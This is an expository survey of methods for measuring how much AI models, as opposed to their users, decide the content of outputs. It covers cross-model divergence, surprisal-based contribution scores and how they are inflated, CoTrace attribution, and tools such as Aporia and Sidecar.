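When asked what share of profits a car manufacturer should spend on extra safety features, people gave a median answer of 15% and models gave a median of 5%. Half of the models' answers were within 2 percentage points of their median, compared with 5 points for people. The models mostly agreed with each other on a figure far below people's, as we would expect if they shared a default.

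When asked how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, models usually gave longer periods than people did, but their answers also varied much more. The median was 90 days among models and 10 among people, and a randomly chosen model answer was higher than a randomly chosen human one about 94% of the time. Half of the models' answers were at least 60 days from the models' median, while half of people's answers were at least 8 days from theirs.

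The study reports this kind of scatter for 22 questions. The models' answers were less scattered than people's on 13 of them, more scattered on 5 and equally scattered on 4. The published results pool all 26 models, so they don't show how much of the scatter comes from differences between models and how much from variation between runs of the same model. Separating the two would require each model's 20 answers to each question.

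On two questions, about delays to a building project and inappropriate comments by a coworker, none of the tests found a difference between models and people. Patel and colleagues argue that answers to questions like these are unlikely to appear ready-made in the training data. These results are therefore some evidence that models can infer what people think is reasonable, though the models may also have learned typical numbers from similar texts.

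Patel and colleagues conclude that the models generally track human judgments and that no median is wildly off. That fits most of the questions but not immigrant detention, where the models' median was nine times people's. Patel and colleagues also noticed that the models tended to favour the government and companies. For example, the models' median was 12 weeks for the time allowed before a criminal trial, compared with 6 weeks for people, and 12 months for a ban on working for competitors, compared with 6 months for people. The study wasn't designed to test for this tendency, so it needs a separate test.

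Q also depends on which people are sampled. Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and people with a degree, so a sample with more people from those groups would probably make the models look a little more human. Asking for the ideal amount instead of the reasonable one would also change Q.

### Getting answers that people really wrote

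Participants in the legal study earned about $1.40 on average, so paying 500 people cost only about $700. But a cheap online survey is easy to answer with a chatbot. Patel and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources but don't report checking whether AI wrote any of the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues threw out the human answers in their study of metaphors for this reason.

AI-written answers make a shared default harder to see. Suppose a share c of the supposedly human answers comes from AI, with the same mix of options as the average model. The measured reference is then (1 − c)Q + c·m, and because KL divergence is convex,

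KL(m ‖ (1 − c)Q + c·m) ≤ (1 − c) · KL(m ‖ Q)

AI-written answers in the data can hide a shared default but can't make one appear where none exists. If AI wrote 30% of the answers, the measured distance is at most 70% of the true distance, and often much less.

Researchers can supervise participants in person, which costs more, or use answers from before chatbots were common, as Wenger and Kenett did for creativity tests, but old answers can't cover new tools. Supervision doesn't help if models have already changed people's own preferences. A programmer who has used coding tools for two years may have come to prefer Redis because the tools kept choosing it. Q would then move towards the models' choices, and the measured departure would fall even though the models' influence had grown.

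### A worked estimate

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know how three models decide where to keep cached copies. Before reading any outputs, the researcher lists three options: Redis, the service's own memory and the web framework's built-in cache. The researcher then runs each model with the same request, system instructions and scaffold until it has produced 100 working programs.

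After 250 users send the request and before they see a program, the researcher also asks them which option they want. Fifty have no preference. The researcher reports that number separately and uses the other 200 answers as Q.

| | Redis | Own memory | Framework's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model 3 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Average model (m) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
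| Users (Q) | 30% | 50% | 20% |

With equal weights, the entropy of the average model is 1.295 bits and the average within-model entropy is 1.271 bits. The difference, 0.024 bits, is the cross-model divergence. Correcting for small samples lowers it to about 0.015 bits. Three identical models would produce an uncorrected value of 0.024 or more about 4% of the time, so the models probably differ, but not by much.

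The distance from the average model to the users is

KL(m ‖ Q) = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.3) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.2)

= 0.600 − 0.221 − 0.100 = 0.279 bits

Adding the uncorrected divergence gives an average departure of 0.303 bits, and divergence accounts for only 8% of it.

The researcher can estimate the precision of the distance by resampling the 300 programs and 200 answers with replacement a few thousand times and recomputing the distance each time. The standard error here is about 0.08 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from the survey, so asking more users would reduce it more than running the models again.

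A large distance doesn't always mean a shared default, so the researcher should also compare each model with Q separately. Here 30% of users want Redis and all three models choose it more often than that, which points to a shared default. Their individual departures from Q are 0.491, 0.279 and 0.140 bits. Switching to a model with a weaker version of the default can reduce its effect. Moving from Model 1 to Model 3, for example, would bring the choices much closer to what users want, even though the divergence is small.

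The researcher should also check how much the result depends on the survey. If the table showed the users' real preferences, but AI had written 30% of the 200 answers and chosen options in the same proportions as the average model, the survey would have shown 39% wanting Redis, 44% wanting the service's own memory and 17% wanting the framework's cache. The measured distance would have been 0.131 bits, less than half the true value.

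## Estimating the human share from a single conversation

Comparing models and surveying users takes hundreds of programs and survey answers. Several research groups have instead tried to estimate a person's contribution from a single conversation, without running other models on the request.

### How well the prompt predicts the text

Xie and colleagues measure human contribution by how much the prompt helps a language model predict the finished text. The model computes the probability of each token twice, once with the prompt in front of the text and once without it. Adding up −log p over all the tokens gives the text's surprisal, I(y) without the prompt and I(y | x) with it. The score is

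φ = [I(y) − I(y | x)] / I(y)

The numerator is the mutual information between this prompt and this text, which is how much less surprising the prompt makes the text. The score is 1 if the prompt makes the text certain and 0 if it makes the text no less surprising.

Suppose a coding tool's reply begins "Store answers in Redis" and each word is one token. The table gives invented surprisals in bits, where 2 bits means a probability of one in four.

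| Word | No prompt | "Add caching" | "Add caching, using Redis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| answers | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| in | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Redis | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 8 | 6 |

The shorter prompt scores (22 − 8) / 22, or 64%, and the longer one scores 73%.

The figure of 2 bits for "Redis" is correct only if the model picks Redis a quarter of the time when nobody names a cache. If the model always picked Redis, the word would have 0 bits of surprisal, and someone who typed only "add caching" would also score 73%. A stronger default makes the human share look larger, because the score counts the model's lean towards an option as the person's contribution and falls only with the part of the choice left to chance. A model that always gave the same reply to a request would give its user a score of 100%, however vague the request was. This is a serious problem for using the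 score to measure how much a model decides.

An experiment by Xie and colleagues fits this account. When they raised the temperature from 0.3 to 0.9 and kept the prompts the same, the human score generally fell. They consider this correct because the text depends less on the prompt at higher temperatures. But it also means that an operator can raise the measured human share by lowering the temperature.

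Xie and colleagues tested the score on news articles, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts, with 2,000 texts of each kind. They had models polish the full text or write a new one from a summary, a title or, except for poems, a subject of a few words. Scores were highest for polished texts, followed by those written from a summary, a title and a subject. Three people also judged which example in each of 1,500 pairs showed more human contribution. The majority agreed with the score's ranking for 95.93% of pairs.

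That agreement is less impressive than it looks. The pairs included only examples whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and the instructions defined human contribution as the share of the text's information that came from the human input. The annotators were therefore applying the definition behind the score, so their answers don't show whether that definition is a good one.

The score is still practical, because a model other than the one that wrote the text can compute it without changing the order of the four kinds of prompt. On real ChatGPT conversations, one request to edit a text scored 92.86% and one request for creative writing scored 16.14%.

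A second version of the score doesn't need the prompt. It replaces the surprisal with the prompt by a constant, b, for each token:

φ̂ = 1 − b / (average surprisal per token)

Here b is roughly the most surprise per token that would remain in a text given a plausible prompt. For Llama-3 it is about 0.55 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A text averaging 1 nat per token would therefore score 45%. Xie and colleagues interpret this score as the least a person must have contributed. They also tried the method on conversations with several rounds, where the estimate usually fell when the user asked the model to add details and often rose when the model corrected invented facts.

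### Random strings that count as human work

Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) found in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* that the score is easy to inflate. They took requests that gave only the title of a news article and added an instruction to include eight random identifiers, such as "PX-7A9-A11". This raised the average score for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.55 to 0.75. On a smaller set of 30 articles, adding the identifiers raised the score by 20 points, while replacing the title with a summary of the article's key ideas raised it by 17.

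A random identifier is almost impossible to predict without the prompt but almost certain once the prompt is given, so nearly all of its surprisal counts as human contribution. Amin and colleagues show that a text's score is the average of its parts' scores, weighted by each part's share of the surprisal. In their example, the body of an article has 400 nats of surprisal and a score of 0.40, and a list of identifiers has 100 nats and a score of 0.95. The whole text scores 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51. With this weighting, a programmer could get more credit for pasting in a long server address than for deciding how long the service should keep cached copies.

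The person supplied the identifiers, but in a news story they add no event, claim or argument, so a measure of what someone contributed to the story shouldn't rise because of them. Amin and colleagues accept that identifiers count by definition if contribution means every bit a prompt supplies, and that in a laboratory protocol an identifier may be the main contribution.

The score also depends on which prompt the evaluator sees. Amin and colleagues scored each article that models had written with the identifiers twice, first with the full prompt and then with the identifiers removed from the prompt. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same articles averaged 0.85 with the full prompt and 0.15 without the identifiers. The second score is low because the articles still contain the identifiers, and nothing in the shortened prompt explains them. Across seven models, the average difference ranged from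 0.51 to 0.84, and the full prompt gave the higher score for 2,097 of 2,100 articles.

A provider may log everything the model received, while a teacher sees only what a student typed. Paixão and colleagues found that with coding agents, the user's words can be a tiny fraction of what the model receives. An evaluator who treats everything the model received as human input credits the user with choices the operator made in the system instructions.

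The version that doesn't use a prompt has a related weakness, because it treats higher average surprisal as a sign of human work, and rare strings raise that average. Adding eight identifiers to the end of each of 300 articles raised the average estimate from 0.36 to 0.68, and the estimate rose for every article.

The trick didn't raise the score of a polished human draft, which was already high, and asking for rare words or synonyms had little or no effect in a pilot. Amin and colleagues also had each model score only its own texts. Still, the results show that the score measures how well a prompt predicts a text, which can be very different from how much a person contributed.

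### Typed and pasted prompts

A harder problem is that no method relying only on the record of a conversation can show where the ideas in a prompt came from. A person might work out the main ideas of an essay, type them into a prompt and ask a model to polish them. Another person might get the same prompt from a different chatbot and paste it in. The two records would be identical, even though the second person contributed almost nothing.

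Amin and colleagues derive a lower limit on the error this causes. Suppose the person's true contribution is c if they wrote the prompt and 0 if a model wrote it. A method that uses only the record has to give the same estimate, f, in both cases. Its errors are |c − f| and |f|, which add up to at least c, so at least one of them is c/2 or more. If c is 0.8, an estimate of 0.4 is wrong by 0.4 either way, and any other estimate is further off in one of the two cases. A more capable model can't avoid this, because the record doesn't show who wrote the prompt.

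The limit describes the worst case. If a teacher knows that few students paste in prompts from other chatbots, the estimates for a class may be accurate on average. But for a particular student, the teacher would need evidence about how the prompt came about, such as a revision history.

Cross-model divergence doesn't solve this problem either. Running a request on several models can show how much the request left open, but not who wrote it. If a chatbot wrote the request, the comparison would count the chatbot's decisions as the person's instructions.

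### Tracing who introduced each requirement

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) follows a whole conversation instead of scoring one prompt and one text. Its method, CoTrace, uses language models to split each message into small actions and to identify what the conversation is meant to produce, such as a day's itinerary for New York. It then lists the requirements, conditions that the result either meets or doesn't, such as including a rest stop after lunch.

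For each requirement, a model identifies the actions that led to it and scores the influence of each from 1 to 5. Stating a requirement directly scores 4 or 5, and prompting someone else to state it scores 1 to 3. So if an assistant's draft leads the user to ask for a change, both the user and the assistant get points. CoTrace adds up the points for each speaker, separating actions that shape the goal from actions that carry it out.

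Kim and colleagues applied this to 638 real conversations with chatbots from five companies, covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the task, the models earned 11% to 26% of the points for shaping goals and 96% to 99% of the points for carrying them out. (A conference abstract of the same work, *I Didn’t Make the Micro Decisions*, gives about 10% for shaping goals "at the macro level".)

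Models contributed much more to the details. They introduced 33.11% of the requirements in academic writing, 37.74% in planning and 47.03% in data analysis. This fits Anthropic's finding that users of Claude Code made most planning decisions but few execution decisions.

Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of vagueness, with one model playing the user and another playing the assistant. The assistant introduced 30.65% of the requirements when the simulated user had no special instructions, and 69.64% when they encouraged the simulated user to be vague. In one session, the simulated user suggested that two navigation problems might be relevant to a literature review. The assistant then set several firm requirements, including that the review must be one flowing narrative without subheadings. Real users may be vague in different ways, but this is fairly direct evidence that vaguer requests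 leave more of the requirements to the model.

One of the researchers checked samples of CoTrace's output and found 92.2% of the extracted requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels correct. This check can't detect requirements that CoTrace missed. Six of the nine wrong influence labels named the wrong party. In some of these, the user gave a broad goal and the model worked out the specifics, but CoTrace credited mainly the user. If that error is common, CoTrace underestimates the model's share for broad requests, which leave the most for the model to decide.

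The result also depends on which model does the judging. GPT-5.2 attributed 37% of requirements to the assistant, while a small Llama model attributed 77%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's labels were much closer to GPT-5.2's than the Llama model's were. When Kim and colleagues added random errors to 30% of the labels, the models' share of goal-shaping changed by only 0.7 percentage points, but a judge that consistently favoured one side could distort the result much more.

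### Choices that nobody mentions

CoTrace counts only requirements that someone states in the conversation. Its instructions also exclude implementation methods and one-off decisions. If a coding tool uses Redis without mentioning it, CoTrace probably doesn't record that choice.

This could explain why the models introduced surprisingly few of the requirements in conversations with agents: 5.33% in academic writing, 5.56% in data analysis and 18.35% in planning. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative than chatbots in shaping goals. But the agents may have made just as many choices without announcing them.

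A simulation supports both explanations. When Kim and colleagues required the agent to send a message before each use of a tool, its share of the requirements rose from 24.5% to 42.9%. They point out that the messages gave the agent more opportunities to propose plans. The messages could also have revealed choices the agent would otherwise have made silently. Telling the two explanations apart would require checking the choices in the finished work.

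Comparing models on the same request avoids this problem, because the researcher reads the finished programs. It also shows what another model would have done, which a single transcript can't. But a comparison of first outputs leaves out everything the user does afterwards.

Suppose someone asks for caching and the tool silently uses Redis, as every other model would. The three methods treat the choice as follows.

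| Method | The user keeps Redis | The user then asks for the service's own memory |
|---|---|---|
| Score of Xie and colleagues for the first prompt and program | Redis counts as the user's contribution | No change |
| CoTrace | No requirement recorded | The new requirement counts mainly as the user's |
| Cross-model divergence | The model's share is zero | No change |

None of these methods records that the model chose Redis in the first place.

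### How later review changes the model's share

Suppose a share r of users check where the program keeps its cached copies and replace the option with the one they want, while everyone else keeps what they got. If checking is equally common whatever people prefer, the mix of options in the finished programs is

(1 − r) · m + r · Q

where m is the average model's mix and Q is what users want. In the invented caching survey, the distance between the two was 0.279 bits. If half the users check, the distance falls to 0.072 bits, and the divergence between models falls from 0.024 to 0.006. Both fall by about three quarters, so a comparison of first outputs can greatly overstate how much models affect the finished programs.

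Individual users benefit less. If the models' choices are unrelated to what each person wants, 65% of users initially get an option they didn't want. If half of them review the choice, that falls to about 33%, so the overall mix can come close to what users want while many people still have the wrong cache.

The calculation assumes that seeing the first output doesn't change what people want, which may not be true. Kim and colleagues examined 30 requirements that users introduced after some indirect influence from the assistant. In 60% of them, the influence came from something the assistant had already provided, such as a draft or a plan. The user stated the requirement, but might have asked for something else after seeing a different draft.

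A user's acceptance is also hard to interpret. Someone who says nothing about Redis may like it, may not care or may not have noticed it. Even an active choice can be hard to credit to the user. One participant in a small study of CoTrace had treated the assistant's suggestions as a list to choose from, and complained that the analysis ignored the work of choosing. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that their score leaves out human editing and selection.

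The same study suggests that people often don't realise how much a model has decided. Ten people planned trips with an assistant and then looked at CoTrace's analysis of their conversations. Nine said it showed them something they hadn't noticed. One agreed with the final plan but said "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". On average, the participants lowered their rating of their own part in carrying out the work by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues caution that the numbers on the screen may have influenced these ratings.

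### Asking users about the gaps

A tool can also ask users about gaps before it fills them. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding tool that does this. The programmer states a goal, and Aporia asks yes-or-no questions about how the program should behave, such as whether to hide reviewers' names from a paper's authors. It gives arguments for each answer and keeps the programmer's answers in an editable list. It also writes tests for each decision and runs them when it writes the program.

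Fourteen programmers used Aporia for one task and Claude Code for another, with the same underlying model. Both tasks involved a website for managing academic conferences and left many choices open. The programmers made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and 13.5 times as many decisions in answer to questions. The first ratio is somewhat subjective because the researchers had to divide the messages to Claude Code into separate decisions by hand.

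Afterwards, the programmers described from memory how their programs behaved, and Kasibatla and colleagues checked the descriptions against the code. Of the rules the programmers described, 12.1% were wrong with Claude Code and 4.7% with Aporia. One programmer thought that users with no connection to a paper could see nothing about it, but those users could open the PDF. People are unlikely to correct a choice like that, because they believe the program already does what they want.

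Users sometimes answer "yes" without making a careful decision. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. Another would normally have said no to limiting each paper to three reviewers, but agreed because the code already had that limit. Kasibatla and colleagues also warn that Aporia may not ask the most valuable questions. Users can add their own decisions, but only if they think of them.

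Even so, the answers to such questions could provide information that comparing models does not. If most users dismiss a question as unimportant, a researcher could give that gap less weight. If many answer "no" when asked to confirm the tool's usual option, that option is probably a default they don't want. Wording half of the questions so that "no" means accepting the default would help show how many people click "yes" regardless of the question.

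*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Sidecar, a tool that shows an agent's unrequested choices while the agent is working. Sixteen people used it to make short videos or simple web applications. Sidecar displayed 54 of the agent's decisions and 58 suggestions for things to explore, and participants opened 40% of these 112 items. Six participants noticed unwanted choices before the agent finished.

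Users don't all care about the same gaps. One designer saw questions about how an application's algorithm should work, which she had deliberately left to the agent, but she wanted to know where it had got the spacing and the font. A programmer might well have wanted the opposite, so a single set of weights for all users could be misleading. Asking everyone about everything isn't a good solution either, since participants found working with Sidecar more mentally demanding than using the ordinary interface, with median ratings of 5.0 and 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Pu and colleagues suggest letting users choose which kinds of decision the tool shows them.
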